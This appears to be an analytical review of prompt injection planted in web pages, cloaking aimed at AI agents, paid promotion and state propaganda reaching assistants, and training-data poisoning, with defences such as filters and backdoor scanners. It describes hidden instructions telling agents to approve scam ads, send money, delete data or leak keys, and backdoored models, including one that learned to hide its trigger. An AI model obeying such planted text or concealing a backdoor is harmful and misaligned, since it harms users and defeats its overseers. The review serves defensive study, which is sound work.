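| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to cues in the markup. HTML shows when a sentence is inside a comment or an invisible block, which is an odd place for something the user should read. Converting the page to plain text removes these cues and makes the instruction look like any other sentence.

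They also caution that low compliance on HTML and raw responses doesn't prove that models resist the instructions. Those formats are much longer, and many runs failed because the page didn't fit in the model's context window. But leaving out the failed runs raises the HTML compliance rate only from 1.1% to 1.4%, so the failures explain little of the gap.

In some plain-text trials, the model may never have received the instruction. The team used the same 100 instructions in every format, but a header appears only in the raw response, and a text converter usually drops comments. If so, the 3.9% understates how often models follow instructions that do reach them. A snapshot can also omit text that the page's styling hides, so its low figure may partly reflect missing text rather than a model that detected the warning signs.

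Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text, compared with 2.4–3.4% for the other groups. The two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, pointed out the injection in 25.1% of their runs, while small models did so in 4.8%. In six runs, the model identified the injection and obeyed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

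The models had no tools and only wrote summaries, so these rates don't show how often an agent would take a harmful action. They also apply to the mix of instructions found on the web, most of which someone wrote once and left in place. An attacker who keeps rewording an instruction until it works, as Syros and colleagues' automated system does, will probably succeed more often.

### How long planted instructions last

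For each Common Crawl page with a planted instruction, the team looked up older copies in the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages.

| Time before October 2025 | Archived pages found | Pages that already held planted text |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 65.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues conclude that planted instructions are highly durable, but they started from pages that still had the text in October 2025 and looked back, so their sample excludes pages that had lost it by then. If another 5,000 pages had contained such text a year earlier and their owners had since removed it, the figure would still be 65.8%, even though almost half of the pages that had the text a year earlier would have lost it.

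The table also can't show whether the practice is growing. The number of archived pages with planted text grew by about half during the year if nobody removed any of the text, but didn't grow at all if owners removed it from as many pages as they added it to.

The January 2026 check gives a better idea of how quickly the text disappears because it returned to instances found in the crawl about three months earlier. Of the instances in page elements, 34% had gone. Some had been in job listings that had closed or forms that had changed. The check didn't cover headers, which an operator may set once for a whole site and then forget.

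An agent that visits those pages now won't find the missing instructions, but the October crawl still contains them, and developers can train on it for years. Khodayari's team released the instruction texts without the addresses, so a developer could search for those texts when cleaning training data.

### What Google and security companies found

In April 2026 Google reported on its searches of several Common Crawl releases, each with 2–3 billion pages. Its researchers first matched common phrases, then had Gemini judge whether the suspicious text fit the page's subject, and finally checked the results by hand. They needed the extra steps because most early matches were research papers, blog posts and other material about prompt injection.

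Most of what remained was unsophisticated. Google found pranks that changed an assistant's tone, requests to add context to a summary, promotion of businesses, and attempts to keep AI agents away, including one site that sent agents to a page that never finishes loading. The few attempts to steal data looked like experiments, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods security researchers published in 2025. It also found commands to delete the user's files, which it considered unlikely to work.

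Google also reports that its malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't say whether it counted pages or sites. If it counted pages, one site that repeats a template could produce a 32% rise in a small category. In Khodayari's data, two hosts account for more than 1,400 pages with the same template. The increase may be real, but two measurements without counts are weak evidence of a trend.

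Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, is more alarming. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, drew on telemetry, the data that a company's systems collect in operation. The report's clearest case is a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Some of the text was invisible, some was encoded, and some repeated the command in several languages. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad-checking system in use.

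Other sites had instructions telling agents to buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. In Unit 42's data, 28.6% of the attempts were meant to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% to destroy data. Only about 1% of Khodayari's instances were meant to make a model run a command. Different samples or labels could explain the gap. Unit 42 grades an instruction by the harm it would do if it worked, so it gives a critical rating to a line on a small website that tells an AI to delete its database. Google treats similar lines mostly as pranks or experiments.

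The two studies also differ on how often planted instructions are visible. Unit 42 found 37.8% of its cases in plain view, compared with 8% of the page-element texts that Khodayari's team could still examine. Khodayari's team loaded each page in a browser and tested whether the text was visible, while Unit 42 doesn't explain how it decided. Unit 42 also doesn't publish how many cases it found or how many pages it examined, so its report is good evidence that particular attacks exist, but not of how common they are.

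The security company Forcepoint published similar evidence in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. In July 2026, Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reported that Zscaler, another security company, had found sites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. People are trying to make money this way, but neither report establishes how many sites are involved.

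### What a search for phrases misses

Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that refuse its crawler, so it contains little social media, which Google has left for a separate study. Common Crawl also doesn't run scripts, so its archive would lack instructions that appear only after a browser loads the page, as some did in the ad-review scam that Unit 42 described.

A list of English phrases also misses instructions in other languages, instructions with unusual wording, and familiar phrases disguised with invisible characters or lookalike letters from another alphabet. Searching for known phrases also affects how sophisticated the attacks appear. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of their instances directly tell the model to abandon its task, but they searched largely for phrases that do this. The attacks Google found were crude partly for the same reason, since a subtle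 attack wouldn't use the best-known phrases.

The biggest gap in these scans is that they miss plain false claims. Neither the hiking comment nor the posts that the supplement forum's moderators blamed on sellers would match anything on the list. In Caville and colleagues' tests, visible false claims moved a business to first place far more often than visible instructions did. The scans may therefore be counting the less effective kind of planted text when the goal is promotion.

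### Pages that only AI agents see

A scan can also miss planted text because the site never sends it to the scanner. This is called cloaking, an old trick for deceiving search engines. It is easy to use against AI agents because many of them identify themselves. A server can recognize a visiting program by the name it gives, its network address, or traces of the software controlling its browser. AI companies publish their programs' names in documentation for site owners, so dishonest owners can look them up.

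Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, demonstrated this on an internal test site with a page of software documentation. People saw the ordinary page, while AI agents received a version with an instruction to prove their identity by supplying a secret key stored on the user's computer. Zychlinski reports that the attack worked in the coding tool Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the paper doesn't give the number of attempts, and all three models are now old. The request looked like a normal login step, so even a scanner that received that version might not have flagged it.

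SPLX's *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes two tests that used no planted instructions. SPLX, which sells AI security products, built a website for an invented designer and showed AI programs a version full of made-up scandals. OpenAI's Atlas browser and other AI tools repeated them. In the other test, Atlas scored five invented job applicants, one of whom had a page that showed AI programs an inflated résumé. She came first with 88 points out of 100. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés that people would see, as downloaded files, she came last with 26.

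Each of the other four applicants got the same score both times, so the altered résumé almost certainly caused the change, although SPLX reports only one comparison. A phrase search would have found nothing on either version of her page.

A site that shows planted text only to ChatGPT's browsing program will send Common Crawl's crawler the harmless page, so the text won't appear in any of the Common Crawl scans. A site can also show planted text only to crawlers that collect training data. A scan of the archive might then find text that someone checking the live page would not, which makes the 34% loss by January 2026 less certain. Khodayari's team reopened pages in an ordinary browser window in case sites were hiding the text from automated browsers, but that wouldn't reveal text shown only to Common Crawl.

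Zychlinski suggests using crawlers that imitate different visitors and comparing the pages they receive. None of the scans described here did this, so they don't measure how many sites already show AI agents a different page.

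## What deployed assistants repeat, and whether it came from training or search

Scans for known phrases also miss paid recommendations. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found hundreds of thousands of probable ones on Chinese platforms. They started by paying a firm that sells generative engine optimisation (GEO) for two articles promoting a company that doesn't exist.

### From two paid articles to 1,985 accounts

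The articles appeared on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts text, and 360kuai, a news platform. The team had paid for the articles, so it knew that the accounts behind them carried paid promotion, and those accounts had also promoted other clients. The team searched the platforms for these clients' names, found more accounts with those names in their titles, and collected more names from them. It also searched Baijiahao, the publishing platform of the search company Baidu.

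The team counted an account as part of the network if it had posted since the start of 2025 and showed at least one sign of coordination: promoting several clients, sharing a title with another account for the same client, or posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

The team identified 3,755 accounts. It collected articles from 2,016 of them, set aside 31 genuine news outlets, and analysed the remaining 1,985. It classed 466,357 of their articles as paid promotion, but only 11% of these name an identified client in the title. For the rest, the team relied on the title's format, a text classifier or the account's history. A human annotator agreed with 89% of the labels in a sample of 153 articles.

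The check on the accounts is less reassuring, because the team's rule accepted five of the seven accounts that an annotator considered ordinary, along with 60 of the 65 that the annotator placed in the network. Seven accounts are too few to estimate how many ordinary accounts the total includes. The search also missed accounts that never put a known client's name in a title, so the network could be larger than the count.

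Nearly all the articles for lesser-known clients promote ordinary goods and services. The accounts have few followers (a median of nine on Bilibili), so the articles depend on search engines and assistants to reach readers. Many are ranked lists with the client at the top. On the network's main Bilibili accounts, such lists and similar buying guides grew from 16% of promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025. For one bicycle maker, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles, many calling the company the king in a supposed hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers.

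Tang and colleagues don't say what their two articles cost, but they list a report in the newspaper *Securities Times* whose headline gives the price of poisoning an AI model as 9.9 yuan, a little over a dollar. A campaign like the bicycle maker's must cost more.

### What nine assistants cited

In October 2026 the team asked nine assistants for recommendations in nine product and service categories that the network's articles targeted, usually three times each. The team could open 1,580 of the distinct pages the answers cited, and used three increasingly loose rules to trace them to the network.

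| What counts as a network page | Share of cited pages |
|---|---|
| A network account wrote it | 4.5% |
| The above, plus apparent copies and pages with a network account's byline | 7.2% |
| The above, plus any page that names the client | 20% |

The lowest figure misses copies on other sites, while the highest includes independent coverage of the clients. Wenxin cited the network most, at 18% of its cited pages under the strictest rule, mainly because it often cites Baijiahao. ChatGPT may have cited only independent coverage, since its share was 0% under the two stricter rules and 16% under the loosest, although Tang and colleagues conclude that every assistant cited the network's articles. The team accessed ChatGPT through versions of GPT-4o, now an old model.

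In a separate test with 14 questions, eight assistants named the network's client in 52% of 334 answers and the leading brand in the category in 68%. These figures don't measure the articles' effect, because an assistant may name a client that sells well or has many independent reviews, and such companies may also buy more promotion. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how often the same assistants would name the same client if the articles didn't exist. The leading brand's rate can't serve as that baseline because it belongs to a different, better-known company.

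The other comparisons have the same problem. Assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page naming it and in 15% of the rest, but a popular brand would appear more often in both pages and answers. Clients with more articles weren't named more often, although 14 clients are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The difference between 52% and 68% isn't statistically significant once answers are grouped by question. The invented company could have provided a real test, as invented brands did in the laboratory studies, but Tang and colleagues don't report asking any assistant about it.

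### The invented fitness tracker

China Central Television had broadcast a similar demonstration in its consumer-rights programme on 15 March 2026. An industry insider used GEO software to produce more than ten fake articles about a fitness wristband with impossible features, and two AI models ranked it highly within days, according to Caixin Global (2026). TechRepublic's *China Probe* notes that the programme didn't name the chatbots. The wristband, called Apollo-9, didn't exist, so the articles must have caused the recommendations, but the demonstration can't show how often the method works.

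Chinese law already required advertising to be identifiable. On 30 April the Cyberspace Administration of China began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and in its second bulletin, on 2 September, it named malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning. The network that Tang and colleagues studied kept publishing but used fewer ranking titles. These fell from 50% of the promotional articles on its main Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, and the number of accounts posting each month didn't fall after the broadcast. In early September the bicycle campaign switched mostly to other formats, chiefly articles that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then gave the client's "real" standing. Tang and colleagues caution that the timing alone doesn't show that the bulletin caused the switch.

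The chatbots almost certainly found the articles by searching, because Apollo-9 reached their answers within days, which is too fast for training. The term "data poisoning" has caused some confusion about this. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026) describes the marketers as poisoning training data.

### How to tell training from search

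The most direct way to test where a claim came from is to ask the assistant the same question with search on and off. If it repeats the claim without searching, it probably learned the claim in training. It may also have picked up the claim from the wording of the question, so researchers need control questions about false claims that nobody has published. If the claim disappears when search is off, a retrieved page probably supplied it, but training may still have affected which pages the model relied on. Outsiders can't always be sure that a commercial assistant has stopped searching.

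Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, using four models that they could control. They asked the models which country various disputed territories belong to, first without retrieval and then with articles from Wikipedia or from state media. State media lowered the models' agreement with Wikipedia in eight of 16 settings and raised it in two. The weights stayed the same, so the retrieved articles caused the changes. But Wikipedia was also the answer key, so lower agreement doesn't by itself show that the answers became less accurate.

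If a claim first appeared after a model's training data ended, the model can't have learned it in training. Comparing dates this way works well for news, but it can't show whether an older claim came from training or search. Developers' cutoff dates are also approximate, because post-training may add newer text. And a model may guess a new rumour if it closely resembles an old one.

Cited pages show what an assistant found, but it may have used other pages without citing them. The Global Disinformation Index reports in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) that Claude Sonnet 5 searched in two ways, one of which produced no citations. An assistant may also cite a page to rebut it, or cite one that agrees with what the model would have said without it.

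To check whether a text came from training, researchers can search for it in open training collections. They can also give a base model, one without post-training, the opening of a document and see whether it continues the text word for word. If it does, that is strong evidence that the model trained on the document or a copy. But a model can learn a claim without memorising any one article, and finding a page in Common Crawl doesn't show that a developer kept it in the training data.

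### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit organisation, argued that the network's main aim was to influence language models, and called this "LLM grooming". A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated them in 33% of their answers, according to Meduza (2025).

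NewsGuard's test didn't separate what the models had learned in training from what they found online, so it can't show that the network's content entered their training data. NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". Some accounts still treat the test as evidence about training, including Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, which states that the network's content enters the training data of major chatbots.

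Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, arguing that assistants cite Pravda sites when little reliable material exists on a subject, a gap they call a data void. Working from Britain and Switzerland in April 2025, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each one to get 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the site to support the false claim.

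The citations came almost entirely from prompts about obscure details in Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have produced them across all kinds of prompts. That doesn't follow if the network deliberately writes about subjects that nobody else covers, and they acknowledge that someone can create such a data void on purpose. Citations also don't show what entered the weights. The results fit the retrieval explanation well but don't rule out an effect through training or an intention to manipulate.

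The newest audits use more questions and newer models. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos reported on how five models handled claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. Of 3,000 answers, about one in six supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). In October the Global Disinformation Index published a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large that used only topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

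| Audit | What it asked about | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false Pravda stories | repeating the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 broad and obscure prompts | supporting the claim | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | one sanctioned outlet's claims | supporting or amplifying the claim | about 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | topics in data voids | repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |

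These figures can't show a trend because the audits used different questions and counted different things. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for counting answers that flagged a story as disinformation. GDI also counts an answer that attributes a claim to Russia's defence ministry and says it is unconfirmed. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28%. That is about a third of all Mistral's answers and a fifth of Claude's, both well above 5%, but assistants were especially likely to fail on these questions.

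Some of GDI's examples clearly involve search. Claude quoted a 19 July 2026 report by Russian state media that Russian forces had taken the village of Volnoye. GDI also tested Claude with 191 sites blocked. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for one with it. Yet Claude agreed with the claim in 10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show a difference. With the sites blocked, the claims may have come from other pages, the wording of the questions or the model's weights.

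### Has Pravda reached the weights?

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, looked for evidence that models learn Pravda content in training. It found that the number of English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open Meta model, could complete articles from their opening sentences. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test couldn't show whether newer models have learned from the network.

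DFRLab therefore tried older propaganda. When given the first sentence of a January 2023 article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, the model reproduced the article almost word for word. The article falsely claimed that the United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had saved it at least 17 times. But DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian site, Reliable Russian News, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages. The RT result shows only that the model memorised the text, not that it would assert the article's claims when a user asks about Ukraine.

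DFRLab says that training data "has already been compromised" and cites the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents are enough to poison a model. The documents in that experiment all contained the same trigger followed by gibberish, whereas Pravda's articles make many different claims and have no trigger. Some developers also remove such material, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from its data.

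Counting documents by domain can exaggerate the problem. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for sites on a list of 306 supposed Pravda domains and found nearly two million documents from 2024. But his counts start in 2013, years before the network existed, and two thirds of the documents are in Ukrainian or Slovak. Long-established newspapers in both countries have "Pravda" in their names, so his list may have included some of them. Brandizzi classes only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

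### State media in training data

The evidence for influence through training is stronger for ordinary state media than for the Pravda network. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open training dataset, for passages that matched Chinese state-coordinated media. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language documents. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

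The researchers then gave Llama 2 13B, an open model, additional pretraining on state-coordinated text. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Such text can therefore shift a model's answers, but the experiment doesn't measure how much it shifts those of commercial models, which are trained on it mixed with far more other text and then go through post-training.

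Commercial models give more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries where one language dominates, and found that models answered more favourably about governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. They describe the result as correlational. Other text in those languages may also favour the government, because people living under censorship write cautiously.

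Messing, a co-author, repeated the tests with newer models and found that they complete distinctive state-media phrases far more often than the older ones did. The newer models also complete ordinary web text more often, so the increase doesn't show that state media has become more influential.

Li and colleagues searched for state media in the FineWeb collection. In English, government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025, mostly because independent public broadcasters began to block crawlers late in that period. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages, so the controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%. State media make up a much larger share of pages in languages with little web text. They supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages, and more than half of those came from controlled outlets.

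Governments publish this material mainly for people, but it can end up in AI training data without being aimed at models. DFRLab, Waight and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, whose work appeared between April and October 2026, report no case in which someone deliberately altered a released model by planting text in crawled pretraining data. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a dormant backdoor has no visible effect and a slight preference for one brand looks much like ordinary popularity. To prove that planted text caused either, researchers would need the model's training data and, ideally, a second model trained without the suspect documents. For commercial models, only the developer has that data, and the developer would first have to know what to look for.

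## Defences before and after training

Developers can defend against planted text while collecting pages, while turning them into training data, or after training. Researchers have tested few of these defences on text planted in ordinary web pages. They have tried most detectors on small fine-tuning datasets, and most scanners on models whose backdoors came from fine-tuning.

### Checking what was collected

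Cryptographic hashes stop the attack on expired image domains but also reject images that a site has merely resized. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would accept these images, but Carlini and colleagues advise against it because an attacker could craft a harmful image with a matching hash.

The team estimated the effect of two proposals for Wikipedia. The first is to copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take about 2.5 hours on average to remove vandalism, so an edit made at a random moment would be live for roughly a tenth of the copying period, and about 90% of the edited articles would be copied without the vandalism. The remaining 10% is higher than the 6.5% success rate the team estimated for well-timed edits under the current order. But the 6.5% is a deliberately cautious lower bound, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much random order would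 help.

The second proposal is to hold each copy for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the hold would cut the vandalism in the copy to a fifth of its original level. Both estimates come from past editing records, and both defences would be weaker for articles that few people watch.

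Carlini and colleagues offer only a tentative defence for the wider web, which is to trust an item only if it appears on many different sites, and they left it for future work. This defence would stop someone who controls a single site, but not someone who posts the same false claim about water filters on a thousand forums.

### Why quality filters miss planted text

Developers usually train quality classifiers on stand-ins for good writing, such as resemblance to Wikipedia or educational value. A classifier gives each page one score, which is enough to decide whether the page is worth training on, but has no information about who wrote each sentence or why. A planted comment barely changes its thread's score, so raising the minimum score would remove honest threads along with the poisoned ones.

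These filters can still catch poison that makes a whole document look odd. Bouaziz and colleagues crafted texts to teach a model a secret response and made no attempt to disguise them. When they ran an off-the-shelf Nvidia classifier on these texts, it rated every one as low quality. They also suggest filtering by perplexity, but they give figures only for the planted texts, so it's unclear how much ordinary text such a filter would remove.

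Graf and colleagues propose three changes to the curation pipeline, none of which they tested. The simplest is to recognise comments during text extraction and either drop them or filter them separately. Dropping them would close the route that HALFLIFE measured, wherever the extraction tool recognises a comment. But on a hiking forum the posts are the main text, so a developer would have to choose between keeping the planted post and losing the thread.

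Another proposal is to use provenance, for example by giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. These made up only about 0.8% of crawled pages, so the developer would lose little data. An attacker could respond by opening accounts on other sites.

The third defence is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat new user-written text as riskier. This alone would also flag every honest new comment. A developer could instead accept a comment only after it had appeared in two crawls some months apart, which would give moderators time to delete malicious ones. That wouldn't help on sites without moderators or with pages crawled only once.

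Site owners could also require accounts, limit how fast visitors post and flag repetitive comments. WordPress runs most of the pages with comments in Graf's sample, so a change to its default settings could affect many sites.

### How much a filter has to catch

Suppose that n planted documents would reach the training data without a filter, and that k of them are enough for the attack. A filter's recall, r, is the share of planted documents it removes, so (1 − r)n remain. To leave fewer than k, the filter needs

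r > 1 − k/n

The table uses k = 250, which was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, and a survival rate of about 4%, which Graf and colleagues' figures imply for comments.

| Planted documents without the filter (n) | Comments posted (approx.) | Recall the filter must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13,000 | 50% |
| 2,500 | 63,000 | 90% |
| 25,000 | 630,000 | 99% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall. That holds for behaviours a model learns from a few hundred documents. But the command they planted nearly disappeared when they cut the poisoned data to a tenth, which is the reduction a filter with 90% recall would achieve.

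If a filter has recall r, an attacker must plant 1/(1 − r) times as many documents to get the same number through, which is ten times as many at 90% recall and a hundred times as many at 99%. This assumes that the filter catches the attacker's text as often as it caught the test examples. An attacker who can run the same filter privately will keep only wording that passes, and recall on that wording may be close to zero.

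A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless text would discard about ten million documents from a collection of a billion. A developer who already throws away most crawled pages might accept that loss, but nobody could check all the flagged documents by hand to find the 250 that an attacker wrote.

### Detectors tested on fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for a developer to examine every example closely. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, added 100 planted examples to 5,040 ordinary ones about mathematics. The planted examples taught the model to reveal other contributors' questions. Each paired a request for a question on some topic with an ordinary question, so nothing looked harmful.

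The tests covered three anomaly detectors, each run on the instructions alone, the responses alone and both together, plus a language model that judged each example's quality and safety. Five of these ten settings found no planted examples. The best setting overall found 38.8% of them, but nearly two thirds of the examples it flagged were harmless. Another found 40%, but only 2% of its flags were correct. The language model found 4.1%. Since 50 planted examples were enough to increase the leakage substantially, even the best detector would have left too many in the data.

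Training loss didn't help identify the poisoned examples in a different attack, which taught a model to refuse certain requests. Some researchers had suggested that poisoned examples are harder to learn and so have a higher loss. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Removing the half with the highest loss eliminated 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as removing half at random.

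A filter can fail even when it is given a full description of the attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love, for example, the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday questions. They deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the country, then fine-tuned other models on the rest. Those models often named the United Kingdom as their favourite country.

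The team first tested its filters on a standard backdoor with an odd trigger word, and they caught every poisoned example. On the new data, no filter flagged more than 6% of the examples, not even a language model given the target and the method. Having another model paraphrase every answer had a larger effect than the "marginal reductions" the team describes. It cut the rate at which GPT-4.1 Mini named Ronald Reagan, another target, from 78% to 24%, which is still far above the near-zero rate of a clean model.

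Someone who posts comments couldn't easily carry out this attack, because most of the datasets were entirely poisoned and success depended on the poisoned share, not the number of examples. The result shows that inspecting text one example at a time can miss poisoned data, but it doesn't show that an attacker could exploit this weakness through web comments.

### Looking for an unknown trigger

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how well an attack hides in the data from how well it hides in the finished model. An attack that passes every text filter may therefore still leave traces in the weights.

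Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for such traces without knowing the trigger or the response. The scanner first prompts the model with markers from its chat format, which can make the model repeat memorised training examples, sometimes including the trigger. It then tests fragments of that text as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less random. Parts of a trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact string.

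According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. It was less reliable when the backdoor made a model write insecure code, where the response varies. Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's servers.

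*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights, which requires access to those weights. The method in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) needs only a model's answers, which it feeds back in as new prompts until a trigger appears.

| Method | What it needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
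|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | the weights | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Changes in the weights | weights before and after fine-tuning | every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Output-to-input loops | answers only | 23 triggers, in 2.16% of rounds | 0.17% of rounds on clean models |

The zero in the second row was obtained only after a correction. The original version flagged two of the six clean models because they had been fine-tuned at a lower learning rate (the size of each update to the weights). The gap between clean and backdoored models was also much narrower in Qwen models than in the model used to develop the method, and the Qwen threshold is based on a single clean model.

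None of these tests covers a backdoor that came from crawled web text. If the poison entered during pretraining, a developer may have no clean earlier version to compare weights with. Entering chat markers may also be less likely to make a model leak prose scattered through billions of pages than fine-tuning examples. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further clean training stopped a model from reacting to strings that merely resembled the trigger, so Microsoft's scanner would lose one of its clues.

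Memorisation can be weak even after fine-tuning. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found little sign of it in their own backdoored model, and their method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* doesn't depend on it. They take a public model they assume to be clean and train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the internal values a model computes as it reads. The copy learns the ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one, so the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

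The team ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference. For eight backdoored models, the ten highest-ranked groups scored between 0.30 and 0.74 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scores about 0.02. The method takes roughly as much compute as a short fine-tuning run. But a person has to interpret the resulting list of suspicious subjects, and the method needs test prompts near the trigger. The team had specified a few such groups by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That is plausible for a trigger about Harry Potter, but much less so for Hu and colleagues' row of unusual punctuation marks.

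A search for any hidden rule can also turn up harmless ones. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* points out that a model answers in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", which works much like a backdoor. *Patronus* (2025) found that its search of poisoned models flagged words that no attacker had planted as triggers.

Questioning a model directly detects general preferences better than backdoors. Draganov and colleagues asked each model about its favourite things and had a second model judge whether something was off. The second model flagged every test of the ordinary attack, but also 30% of tests of a clean model. The same questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

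### Removing what a model has learned

If the developer knows the unwanted behaviour, fine-tuning on its opposite can take few resources, as it did for Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor. But the model may then only appear clean. Haselhorst and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which training against the unwanted behaviour taught a model to hide its trigger better.

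*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes targeted latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs a model's internal activations during training and teaches it to behave properly anyway. This improved the removal of backdoors from the tested models, even when the developer didn't know the trigger. It reduces the risk under particular conditions but doesn't guarantee that a model has no backdoors.

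Developers can also try to disable the parts of a model that carry the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger caused a switch to French or German. Its method splits a model's activations into features, then suppresses chosen ones. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but had no effect on the response. Suppressing others stopped the language switch. The experiment used known triggers, so a developer would first have to find the trigger by other means.

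### When poison turns up in data already used

Finding planted documents doesn't prove that the model learned anything from them. If the documents contain a trigger, the developer can test it directly, running each prompt many times because a weak backdoor may activate only occasionally. A planted brand preference is harder to check. The clearest test is to train two small models, one with the documents and one without, and compare them. Graf and colleagues' largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, took about nine hours to train on four servers of Nvidia H100 chips, or about 288 chip-hours if each server had the usual eight chips.

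Retraining from scratch is the most dependable remedy if the developer finds nearly all of the planted documents. The computation required is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 7 billion parameters trained on Dolma 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would need about 600 times as much computation as Graf's, or some 176,000 chip-hours. The most advanced models are far larger, and the developer would also have to repeat post-training and safety tests.

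Restarting from a saved state usually avoids little retraining. If n planted documents were spread evenly through training and k were enough to poison the model, the developer would have to restart from a point before the model had seen k of them. The share of the run to repeat is then 1 − k/n, the same expression as for the filter, or 90% when n is 2,500 and k is 250. Restarting avoids much more retraining if the poison was only in a late phase, such as the 100 billion selected tokens that Olmo 3's developers added after pretraining.

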